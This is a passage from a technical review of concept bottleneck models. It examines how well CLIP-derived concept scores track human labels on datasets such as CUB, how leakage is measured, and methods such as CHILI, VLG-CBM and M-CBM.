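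They also showed that a single vector per scene can follow such a rule by including a product of properties. If red and cube count as +1, and blue and sphere as −1, a red cube and a blue sphere give $(+1)(+1)+(-1)(-1)=2$, while a blue cube and a red sphere give $(-1)(+1)+(+1)(-1)=-2$. Adding this value to the vector as an extra entry would distinguish the two captions, which are identical as sums of word vectors. Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-like models from scratch on artificial scenes. Given enough combinations in training, the models recognised new ones almost perfectly, and their vectors had this kind of multiplicative structure. The models had to see about half of the possible objects when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more.

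In a label-free bottleneck, then, the image vector could still contain a useful beak signal even if the "curved beak" score is useless. These results don't show that it does, because they come from coloured shapes and generated animals, which are much simpler than a half-hidden beak. Finding the signal would require photographs labelled for the concept.

### Which failures have shrunk

In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 models that, like CLIP, encode images and text separately. They generated 80 realistic scenes and edited each one about 22 times, changing one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin. An edit changes 8% of the pixels on average. A model passes a test if both matching image-caption pairs score higher than both mismatched pairs, which random scores would achieve 16.7% of the time.

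The table compares this test with ColorSwap, an older test in which two objects swap colours but the two images also differ in other ways.

| Model | Difference from the original CLIP | CompoSET | ColorSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| NegCLIP | Fine-tuned with hard negatives | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| MetaCLIP-2 H/14 | Larger model, different selection of training data | 8.9% | 20.7% |
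| SigLIP-2 SO400M | Larger model, newer training method | 13.9% | 39.7% |
| DreamLIP B/16 | Detailed captions | 13.7% | 61.0% |

Newer models have improved on both tests, but none of the 22 reaches 16.7% on CompoSET. The images do not explain the low scores, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generative model that compares the options directly, reached 42.5% on a sample of 200 tests.

A model can score below 16.7% even when it has a weak signal for the right match, because a fixed preference for one caption or image can hide that signal. Suppose a red tin scores 25.0 with "a red metal tin" and 25.6 with "a blue metal tin", while a blue tin scores 24.8 and 25.5. The model fails because the "blue" caption scores higher on both images. Yet changing the tin from red to blue lowers the "red" score by 0.2 and the "blue" score by only 0.1, which is a weak signal in the right direction. Scores below 16.7%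 therefore do not mean that the models tend to prefer the wrong match, which is what Delisle and Perona infer for swapped colours.

The 22 models pass between 17.2% and 52.4% of the tests in which one object changes colour, but 21 of them pass at most 5.8% of the tests in which two objects exchange colours. The exception, DreamLIP, passes 18.6%. Newer models thus detect a new colour fairly often, but they still rarely detect which object has it.

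Hard negatives have helped less than early results suggested. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions and similar images as hard negatives, and the resulting model, NegCLIP, raised accuracy on their attribute test from 62% to 71%. Delisle and Perona conclude that this training does not transfer to edited images, because NegCLIP scores 7.0% on them while a different CLIP model scores 7.8%. However, the CLIP version that NegCLIP started from scores only 4.4%. Some of the gains on older tests may also be misleading. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that many methods train on COCO, which also supplies the images and captions for several of these tests.

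Detailed captions have produced the clearest progress, as the information imbalance explanation predicts. DreamLIP nearly equals the best CompoSET score despite using much less training data. But longer captions alone may not be enough. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports marginal gains from fine-tuning SigLIP on longer captions, but considerable gains from a training method focused on the individual concepts in a caption. DreamLIP also splits its long captions into short pieces and matches each piece to the image. Matching a piece that mentions only the beak rewards the image encoder for representing the beak, while matching a long caption that also names the curlew may not.

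## How well concept scores agree with human labels

People can see whether a photograph shows a curved beak, so human labels offer a direct check on concept scores. Label-free bottlenecks rarely get this check because people build them mainly for datasets without concept labels. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) ran the check on three datasets that have concept labels. They compared a bottleneck trained on those labels with bottlenecks that learn their concepts from CLIP and other pretrained models.

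### Pretrained models as annotators

Shapes3d consists of computer-generated scenes with one object each. Its 42 concepts are ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight object sizes and four object shapes. The task is to tell whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, such as "smiling" and "wearing necktie". One of the attributes is gender, and the task is to predict it from the other 39. On CUB, the task is to recognise 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

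Debole and colleagues trained five models on each dataset. The baseline learns concepts from the dataset's own labels. LaBo and Label-free CBM use CLIP's scores, and VLG-CBM uses labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. For the fifth model, they asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images, whether each training image contained each concept.

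They also compared the pretrained models' annotations with the reference labels. The table lists precision (the share of positive annotations that are correct), then recall (the share of present concepts that the annotator finds).

| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

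On Shapes3d, LLaVA does little better than guessing, since picking one floor colour, one wall colour and so on at random would find about 12% of the concepts. CLIP does better but still misses most of the colours and shapes. Because the words for colours and shapes are common, Debole and colleagues suspect the problem is that the artificial scenes differ too much from the images these models were trained on.

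CLIP's figures also benefit from a training step that a label-free bottleneck doesn't have. CLIP produces scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so Debole and colleagues trained a small classifier for each concept to convert its scores into labels.

LLaVA also received extra information, because every question began with the name of the image's class. On CelebA, the prompt therefore gave the person's gender before asking about lipstick or a necktie. If LLaVA's answers relied on gender stereotypes, the concept labels would partly reflect the gender given in the prompt.

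### Good class predictions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues evaluate the class predictions with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For the concepts, they report the AUROC averaged over all concepts. They prefer it to accuracy, which is misleading for rare concepts. A model that never predicts a concept found in 5% of images is right 95% of the time.

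| Model | Shapes3d: class F1 | Shapes3d: concept AUROC | CelebA: class F1 | CelebA: concept AUROC | CUB: class F1 | CUB: concept AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the dataset's labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Trained on LLaVA's answers | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
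| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Many of the concept values are strangely low. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a value of 0.25 would mean that the scores usually rank images in the wrong order. Debole and colleagues don't explain this. A related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, would produce values in this range, because guessing scores only the fraction of images that have the concept. The figures are therefore safer for comparing models on one dataset than for judging any model against 0.5.

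Even so, the comparison shows that how well a model predicts classes is a poor indicator of concept quality. On Shapes3d, Label-free CBM recognises red pills almost as well as the baseline, although its concept scores are far worse. On CelebA, it predicts gender better than the baseline (0.99 against 0.95), but its concepts are again worse.

The CUB results are the clearest. LaBo and Label-free CBM both get their concepts from CLIP and have the same concept AUROC, but their class F1 differs by 41 points on a 100-point scale. Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's low F1 to its backbone, because every other model on CUB starts from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species. VLG-CBM has much better concept scores than Label-free CBM but recognises fewer species.

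To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They then train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one with the true labels and one with the model's scores. A classifier with only irrelevant concepts should do badly, so it is suspicious if the model's scores do better than the true labels. The measure averages these gaps over all $k$ list lengths:

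$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\left(F_1^{\text{scores}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\right)$$

$Z$ is 1 minus the average F1 with the true labels, so LEAK is at most 1. For example, suppose a list has two concepts, with F1 values of 0.5 and 0.9 using the true labels and 0.8 and 0.85 using the model's scores. Only the first concept has a higher F1 with the model's scores, by 0.3. The average F1 with the true labels is 0.7, so $Z$ is 0.3 and LEAK is $0.3/(2\times0.3)=0.5$.

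On Shapes3d, LEAK is 0.81 for LaBo and 0.64 for Label-free CBM, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. On CelebA, LEAK reaches 0.99 for the model trained on LLaVA's answers, perhaps because the prompts revealed the gender. On CUB, all four models without human labels score 0.02 or less, below the baseline's 0.10.

These models may still have leakage despite the CUB result, because LEAK detects it only when the scores predict the class better than the true labels do. The usual 112-attribute version of CUB gives every photograph of a species the same labels, so the true labels identify the species almost perfectly and the scores can't do noticeably better.

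Two further measures test whether each score is about its own concept. Both use a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the true concepts from the model's scores. Disentanglement is 1 if each score helps to predict only one concept and 0 if each score helps equally with all of them. The oracle impurity score, for which lower is better, allows for concepts that really occur together, such as baldness and a beard, by comparing the result with that of a forest that uses the true labels as inputs. On CUB, Label-free CBM has a disentanglement of 0.19 and an impurity of 0.16, compared with 0.75 and 0.09 for the baseline.

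### The same expert vocabulary for every method

Published bottlenecks differ both in their concepts and in how they score those concepts. Debole and colleagues removed the difference in concepts by giving every method the dataset's own concept list. On CUB, that list has 112 concepts, compared with 370 in the original Label-free CBM, 723 in VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 in LaBo.

All three methods predicted classes less well than in the original papers. The baseline does well with the expert concepts, so a lack of information in those concepts does not explain the difference. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list of concepts lets a bottleneck retain more information about the class, even if the concepts mean little. This fits the finding that random words work well for classification when there are enough of them.

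But the experiment changed the wording as well as the number of concepts. The expert list contains terse phrases such as "buff upper-tail", "perching-like" and "all-purpose beak", which people would seldom write in a caption. GPT-3's phrases are closer to ordinary language. Randomly cutting the original lists to 112 phrases would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer concepts.

### Human attributes and CLIP scores as inputs

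Yan compared human labels and CLIP scores on CUB by using each as the input to a linear classifier of species. The classifier reaches 47.38% accuracy with 312 human yes-or-no labels per photograph, and 52.60% with CLIP's scores for the same human-designed attributes. Yan concludes that the human labels are noisier than CLIP's scores.

CLIP's scores may contain finer visual evidence than yes-or-no labels. Every curved beak gets the same label, but a score could be higher for a curlew's long, strongly curved beak than for a slightly curved one. This difference would help identify the species and would still reflect the beak's shape.

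The other possible reason is class association. When a curlew sleeps with its beak under its wing, an annotator correctly marks the curved beak as absent. That label makes the species harder to identify, while an incorrectly high score makes it easier. Species accuracy can therefore reward errors in the attribute scores.

The same effect appears when people provide all the labels. Yun and colleagues reached 98.0% with true attributes, but that result depended on giving every photograph of a species the same list of attributes.

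Annotators' confidence ratings don't show how noisy the human labels are. Yan's classifier is less accurate (43.37%) when the labels include these ratings, so low-confidence labels evidently still contain useful information. With only the 32 attributes annotators were most confident about, accuracy falls to 9.78% with human labels, compared with 28.69% with CLIP's scores. Annotators may be most confident about attributes that many species share, and yes-or-no labels for those attributes can't distinguish the species.

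Other evidence on CUB favours the explanation that CLIP's scores contain species information. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that the scores can't rank photographs of one species by whether a concept is visible, and Yun and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the scores often relies on attributes the species lacks. In a more direct test, people would order photographs by how curved the beaks are, and researchers would check whether CLIP's scores follow that order within a species.

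### What CUB's labels measure

These comparisons all depend on CUB's labels, which Saralajew and colleagues audited in October 2026. The original dataset has image-level labels, for which one online worker judged each photograph. Most work on concept bottlenecks instead uses class-level labels, which researchers produced by taking a majority vote over the photographs of each species. They then dropped attributes that applied to too few species, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

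The two kinds of label agree on about 82% of pairs of photograph and attribute. Keeping only the labels the worker was fully certain about raises agreement to just 84%, so hesitant answers are not the main cause of the disagreement.

Saralajew and colleagues identify three sources of disagreement. Pose, occlusion or low resolution can hide a part that the species normally shows. The majority vote removes variation between sexes and plumages. Workers also make mistakes, such as labelling the belly and tail in a photograph that shows only the head. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked the attribute as present but the class-level label is "absent", so hidden parts can't explain most of the disagreements.

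With class-level labels, every photograph of a species is labelled with the same attributes. A model that recognises the species can therefore predict every label correctly without detecting the attributes in the photograph. It can even be marked correct on the colour of a leg that is under water. Saralajew and colleagues trained an ordinary concept bottleneck model on these labels, and it predicted them with 94.6% accuracy. The same model's accuracy on image-level labels was 81.1%.

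If Debole and colleagues used class-level labels in their comparison, this casts doubt on the 97% precision and 90% recall reported there for Grounding DINO. Those figures imply agreement well above 82%, so the detector would match the labels better than the people who looked at each photograph did. That could happen if many of the disagreements are workers' mistakes. Otherwise, the detector's annotations must have included information about the species, as LLaVA's did through the prompt.

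Image-level labels, by contrast, describe the photograph but don't contain enough information to identify most birds. Saralajew and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the true image-level values of the 112 attributes, and the best one identified the bird in 37.5% of the photographs. Yan's result of 47.38% is higher, probably because it is based on all 312 attributes.

Concept bottlenecks on CUB often exceed 70% accuracy, above the reference figure of 37.5%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because an image can show degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no label omits, and because some labels are wrong. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the middle of a reference range rather than a limit. We still need to explain where a bottleneck with 70% accuracy gets its additional information.

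### Limiting each score to a small patch

Saralajew and colleagues looked for that source by restricting how much of the photograph each concept score can use. They compared a ResNet50, whose features can draw on the whole image, with versions of BagNet, a network whose features each depend on one small square of the image. The largest square measures 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image. A concept's score is its highest value over all squares.

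They trained the networks to predict class-level concept labels, without training them directly on species. Then they froze the concept scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them. The classifier's accuracy measures how much species information the scores contain.

| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
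| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels, also trained on species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Using 33-pixel squares instead of the whole image lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only five, so much of the species information in the scores comes from beyond a small patch. Training on species as well raises species accuracy by 12 points but makes the concepts much less accurate, which is direct evidence that this kind of training changes what the scores represent.

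Saralajew and colleagues point out that changing the backbone may alter more than the visible area. Smaller squares also make shapes and patterns harder to recognise. The 43% figure, which is close to the 37.5% from true attributes, comes from a model trained on class-level labels, but the same model gives 25% when trained on image-level labels.

A concept score can come from a small patch in the wrong part of the image. With class-level labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the correct part in 80% of cases, but scores for body concepts did so in only 18%. Many scores for bodies, wings and tails came from the head, which is a good guide to the species. With image-level labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

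All of these models learned from human concept labels and none used CLIP's scores, so the percentages don't apply to CLIP. The limits of CUB's labels still apply, because they affect any method tested on those labels. CLIP's image vector summarises the whole photograph, so its score for a wing can also draw on the head or the background. CLIP may share the models' tendency to use the head, because a caption that only names the species, like a class-level label, stays the same when a part is hidden. Nobody has tested this last point by restricting CLIP to small patches and repeating the experiment.

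### Synthetic images with known concepts

Artificial images avoid the problem of unreliable labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used CUB, whose labels they describe as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. They built an alternative from drawings of robots. A known formula uses the shapes of a robot's head, feet and other parts to set the probability that it is a Glorp rather than a Drent, the two types of robot. The researchers therefore know which concepts each image shows and how much each one affects the robot's type.

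They report two published measures of leakage. In simplified form, and using the mutual information $I$ introduced earlier, these are

$$\mathrm{CTL}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\left[I(\hat c_i;Y)-I(c_i;Y)\right],\qquad \mathrm{ICL}=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left[I(\hat c_i;\hat c_j)-I(c_i;c_j)\right]$$

Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the additional information that the model's prediction $\hat c_i$ for concept $i$ contains about the class $Y$, compared with the concept's true value $c_i$. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the additional information that predicted concepts contain about each other, compared with the true concepts. For example, ICL rises if the score for "round head" also contains information about the shape of the feet.

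An ordinary bottleneck trained on true concept labels has a CTL of 0.052 and an ICL of 0.012. ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution, has the highest values of the four designs tested, at 0.108 and 0.041. ECBM, which trains concept detection and class prediction together, has values near zero (0.002 and 0.000), but only because it predicts the class directly from the image, without needing its concepts. A low value therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts well. Each result comes from a single training run, and Skirzyński and colleagues don't report CTL or ICL for concepts labelled by CLIP.

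Skirzyński and colleagues tested CLIP-labelled concepts by replacing wrong values with true ones. They corrected every concept on images where a correction was likely to change the prediction. Besides the robots, they used 25 of CUB's bird species and Derm7pt, a set of skin photographs with seven concepts labelled by clinicians.

| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
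|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | True values | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Robots | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| CUB, 25 species | Human annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, 25 species | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 84.8% | 44.5% |
| Derm7pt | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Corrections help the models trained on true or human labels and hurt those that rely on CLIP. On CUB, the label-free model is more than twice as accurate as the other model before correction and much less accurate after it, although this result comes from one training run.

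The test is fairer than the one by Yun and colleagues, who replaced CLIP's scores with zeros and ones. Here an absent concept gets the 5th percentile of the scores in the training data, and a present concept gets the 95th. But an image whose scores are all extreme is still unusual, which could cause some of the loss.

In a control experiment with the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the exact scores with the model's own answers, so that a concept it considered present stayed present. Accuracy on the corrected robots still fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points when the true values were used. Most of the harm therefore comes from losing the exact scores, whether or not the new answers are right. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to information leaked through the exact scores, but the extreme values that replaced them could also lower accuracy. Using typical scores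 instead of extreme ones would show how much of the loss remains.

### Ranking, calibration and accuracy at a threshold

Scores can "agree" with human labels in different ways. The AUROC measures one of these, ranking quality, which is high if images with the concept score above images without it. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change it.

Scores read as probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the concept appears. For example, about 80% of the images scored 80% should show it. A raw CLIP score is not a probability, and its overall level is arbitrary, so calibrating it requires labelled images.

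Accuracy at a threshold is the share of correct answers when every score above a cut-off counts as "present". The concept accuracies on CUB are of this kind, as are the annotators' precision and recall. Even when accuracy on single concepts is high, many complete descriptions can contain an error. In another synthetic benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues, a model checks 27 rules on images of Sudoku boards. It judges 97.5% of the rules correctly but makes at least one mistake on a quarter of the boards.

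In the following invented example, one of five photographs shows a curved beak. Both scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Photograph | Curved beak visible | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curlew | Yes | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Sparrow | No | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Gull | No | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Duck | No | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Pigeon | No | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Average score (true share: 0.20)** | | 0.80 | 0.20 |
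| **Accuracy at the cut-off** | | 20% | 80% |

Score A ranks the one photograph of a curved beak above the other four, but it is badly calibrated and classifies all five beaks as curved. Score B is calibrated, because one photograph in five shows a curved beak, and it classifies four of the five correctly. But it contains no information about which beak is curved.

Score A's perfect AUROC could also come from class association, because the only curved beak in the set belongs to the only curlew.

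A user who wants to sort photographs by beak shape needs scores that put them in the right order. Someone who corrects a concept by hand also needs to know which value means "present", and an explanation that lists concepts as present or absent needs a suitable cut-off. Platt scaling, which Skirzyński and colleagues apply to class predictions, turns scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. It could lower score A's values to a realistic level without changing their order, but it can't improve score B, which gives every photograph the same value.

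## Methods for making scores follow the concept

Rescaling a score cannot add missing information about the concept. Researchers have tried four ways of changing what the score measures: removing part of CLIP's score, training on an object detector's labels, naming features that a network already uses, and asking people for a small number of labels.

### Keeping the object's part of the score

Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's scores can't separate photographs that show a concept from photographs of the same class that don't. They propose a correction called CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability) for versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. This type of encoder cuts the image into small patches and processes them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which collect information from the patches and add it to the vector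 for the whole image.

Because the contributions add up to the image vector, the score also splits into a sum:

$$s(I,T)=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}A_{i,l,h}(T)+\epsilon$$

$A_{i,l,h}(T)$ is the dot product of the phrase vector and the vector that head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from patch $i$. The remainder $\epsilon$ covers the other parts of the encoder. For each head, the values for all patches form a map of which parts of the image raise the score for "curved beak".

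CHILI first smooths every map with a median filter, which removes isolated extreme values. Vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in a few patches, so a high value in one of those patches is weak evidence of what the patch shows.

The method then gives each head a weight. This step needs training images with masks that outline a concept. For each image, CHILI marks the patches where the head's value is above the map's average and compares them with the mask $G$:

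$$w_{l,h}=\text{average of }\left(1-e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\right)$$

IoU is the area where the marked patches and the mask overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The constant $\alpha$ controls how fast the weight grows with the overlap. CHILI multiplies each map by $w_{l,h}$ to get the object part and by $1-w_{l,h}$ to get the context part. The new concept score is the sum of the object parts over all heads and patches.

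In an invented example with $\alpha=2$, head A has an IoU of 0.5 with the masks and head B an IoU of 0.05. Their weights are then 0.63 and 0.10.

| Photograph of a curlew | Head A | Head B | Full sum | Object part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak visible | 3.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| Beak hidden | 2.0 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 2.4 |

The full sum ranks the photographs wrongly because head B responds to something other than the beak. Reducing head B's influence corrects the order.

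Kazmierczak and colleagues repeated their comparison of photographs from the same class with the object part as the score. They also tested locate-then-correct, an earlier method that looks for the attention heads responsible for such errors. The table gives the AUROC:

| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's full score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Locate-then-correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
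| CHILI's object part | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

On ImageNet, the photograph that shows the concept now scores higher in about 60 of 100 comparisons instead of 50. On CUB, it scores higher in 53, practically the same as with locate-then-correct. The correction helps, but a user still couldn't rely on the corrected score for a single photograph.

The maps improve slightly. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used them to outline concepts in ImageNet photographs, the average IoU rose from 46.17% for CLIP's full map to 47.74% for the object part. For whole objects, it rose from 57.14% to 60.22%, compared with 44.50% for GradCAM. Most of the ability to locate a part was therefore already in CLIP's full map. But this test can only use images that contain the concept, so it doesn't measure whether the score drops when the concept is missing.

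One reason for the modest gain is that CHILI weights whole attention heads rather than individual patches or phrases. It uses the same weights for "curved beak" and "webbed feet", and it adds up the patches outside the beak as well as those on it. A head that usually attends to the right part of a bird keeps its high weight when that part is hidden, and its output from other patches still counts toward the score. Kazmierczak and colleagues also acknowledge that the split ignores how earlier layers affect later ones. By the last layers, the vector for a background patch can contain information from the bird.

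Replacing the full score with the object part lowers a concept bottleneck's accuracy only slightly, from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. Kazmierczak and colleagues interpret the tiny drop on CUB as a sign that the classifier relies mainly on the objects there. The drop could also be small because the object part, apart from the median filter, is still the dot product of a phrase vector with one vector per image. The final layer can therefore classify images without relying on what the phrases mean, as it does with random words, and accuracy would barely fall even if the new scores followed their concepts no better than the old ones.

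### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM trains its concept layer on labels from the detector Grounding DINO instead of CLIP's scores. Srivastava and colleagues label a concept as present in a training image only if the detector draws a box around it.

A language model lists visual features for each class, as in Label-free CBM. The detector then searches each training image for the features listed for that image's class. The method discards boxes below a confidence threshold, then drops every feature that has no box left in any image. This should remove features such as "loud music", which no detector can find in a photograph.

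The concept layer learns to predict the resulting yes-or-no labels from the features of an image network. Srivastava and colleagues also add cropped images to the training data. They crop an image to a randomly chosen box and label it with only that box's concept, so that the layer trains on, for example, a beak without the rest of the bird. A sparse final layer then predicts the class from the concept scores.

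The box's location affects training only through these crops. On a new photograph, the concept layer uses features of the whole image, so it can draw on any part of it. A test by Jeon and colleagues suggests that it does use parts other than the named one, since VLG-CBM kept about 90% of its score after they deleted the named part.

VLG-CBM classifies accurately even when each class uses few concepts. With a ResNet-18 on CUB, its average accuracy over NECs from 5 to 30 is 75.82%, practically the same as at an NEC of 5. Label-free CBM's average is 69.11%, about 16 points above its accuracy at an NEC of 5. Srivastava and colleagues present VLG-CBM as a model that gives short explanations without losing accuracy.

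### Meaningless names predict the species too

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable explanation. The detector receives only the phrases listed for the image's true class, and every other phrase is labelled "absent". If the language model lists "hooked bill" for shrikes but not for parrots, every parrot is labelled as lacking a hooked bill, because the detector is not given that phrase for parrot images.

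If a phrase is listed for only one species and the detector draws a box for it in most photographs of that species, the concept label is nearly the same as the species label. A neuron trained on that label learns to recognise the species, whatever the phrase describes.

To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with "bird" and a random word, as in "bird pizza". They kept the word "bird" so that the detector would still find boxes in some images, and otherwise ran the published code unchanged. They measured how many concepts a prediction needs with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For image $i$ and class $r$, the contribution of concept $k$ is the absolute value of its score times its weight:

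$$u_{k,r}^{(i)}=\left|\,z_k^{(i)}\,w_{k,r}\,\right|$$

The NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least 95% of the total, averaged over all images and classes. In one of the paper's examples, the largest contributions to "Great Grey Shrike" are 4.64, 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23, and the rest are negligible. Three concepts cover 94% of the total and four cover 97%, so the count for this prediction is four.

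With random concept names like "bird pizza", VLG-CBM comes close to the original network's accuracy of 76.67% on CUB at an NCC of about 1.5, so one or two such concepts are enough to identify the species.

Limiting the number of concepts therefore doesn't prevent this kind of leakage, because a single neuron can cause it if that neuron's labels already identify the species.

De Santis and colleagues then had the detector search every training image for every phrase. Accuracy fell considerably for both real and random names and now depended on the number of concepts. With real names, it was 69.12% at an NCC of 5 and averaged 72.25% over NCCs from 5 to 30. Real names did only slightly better than random ones at low NCCs, and accuracy with random names was still good at high NCCs.

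The change also showed that the concepts are hard to learn. On test images, the concept layer's AUROC against the detector's labels was only 0.62, and for the worst tenth of the concepts it was 0.46, which is worse than chance. Either the image features lack the information or the detector's labels are inconsistent. De Santis and colleagues didn't run the search on ImageNet because they estimate it would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

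### Naming features that a network already uses

A language model that lists concepts in advance may include some that the images don't show or the network can't detect. The Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) of De Santis and colleagues instead starts from a trained image classifier, finds the features that the classifier already uses, and then names them.

To find the features, M-CBM trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the classifier's feature vector $a$ from a layer of neurons $h$, few of which are active at a time:

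$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_E^{\top}(a-b)+b_E\right),\qquad \hat a=W_D^{\top}h+b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$, the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on neuron activity. On CUB, about eight of 512 neurons are active per image, and the rebuilt vectors preserve 98% of the classifier's accuracy. The method then removes neurons that are almost never active.

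Next, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, names each remaining neuron. It receives ten images that activate the neuron strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the non-activating images are random and half resemble the activating ones, so that the name has to capture what sets the two groups apart. The prompt instructs it not to use class names. After near-identical names are merged, M-CBM has 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet, including "black mask across eyes".

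Each neuron's name is only a guess at what the neuron responds to, so the neurons aren't used directly as concept scores. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not, and about half of these images activate the neuron. It labels 25 images at a time and is also shown the 25 images that activate the neuron most. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse final layer predicts the class.

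The table shows class accuracy at an NCC of 5. DN-CBM, an earlier method, also uses a sparse autoencoder but applies it to CLIP and names each neuron after the phrase with the closest text vector.

| Method | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM, with CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
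| VLG-CBM, every phrase on every image | 69.12% | 64.55% | Not run |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |

M-CBM comes closest to the original network on all three datasets. Naming concepts with CLIP's text vectors can go wrong, as it did in DN-CBM. The model mistook a Great Grey Shrike for a Scissor-tailed Flycatcher, and the concepts contributing most to that prediction were named "colors", "kramer" and "field".

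De Santis and colleagues also ran M-CBM with random names. Real names give higher accuracy at an NCC of 3 to 5, but random names do about as well from an NCC of about 10 upwards. This is better evidence for the use claim than VLG-CBM offers, because switching to random names lowers the classifier's accuracy when it can use only a few concepts.

However, De Santis and colleagues left out the 25 reference images for random names, because the images would have revealed the original concept to GPT-4.1. Some of the advantage of real names may therefore come from the images. Labelling real concepts without reference images would separate the two effects.

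Reference images could also reintroduce class association. If the 25 images that most activate a neuron all show shrikes, GPT-4.1 might label other shrikes as having a "black mask across eyes" because they resemble the examples. De Santis and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features of the examples matter by replacing five of the 25 with images of a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked 23.2% of images with that other concept as positive, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives, a difference they call negligible. This suggests that an occasional wrong example does little harm, but the test doesn't cover a set in which every example shows the same species.

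On test images, M-CBM's concept scores agree well with GPT-4.1's labels, with an AUROC of 0.90 on CUB. But GPT-4.1 often disagrees with people. When De Santis and colleagues had it label 293 of CUB's human-annotated attributes, it matched 65.91% of the human labels without reference images and 69.46% with them. Showing it one image at a time raised this to 74.00%, but labeling ImageNet that way would have cost $9,250 instead of $370. Errors by CUB's annotators account for some of the disagreement. It is unclear how much better these figures are than always answering "absent", because that depends on how many of the images had each attribute.

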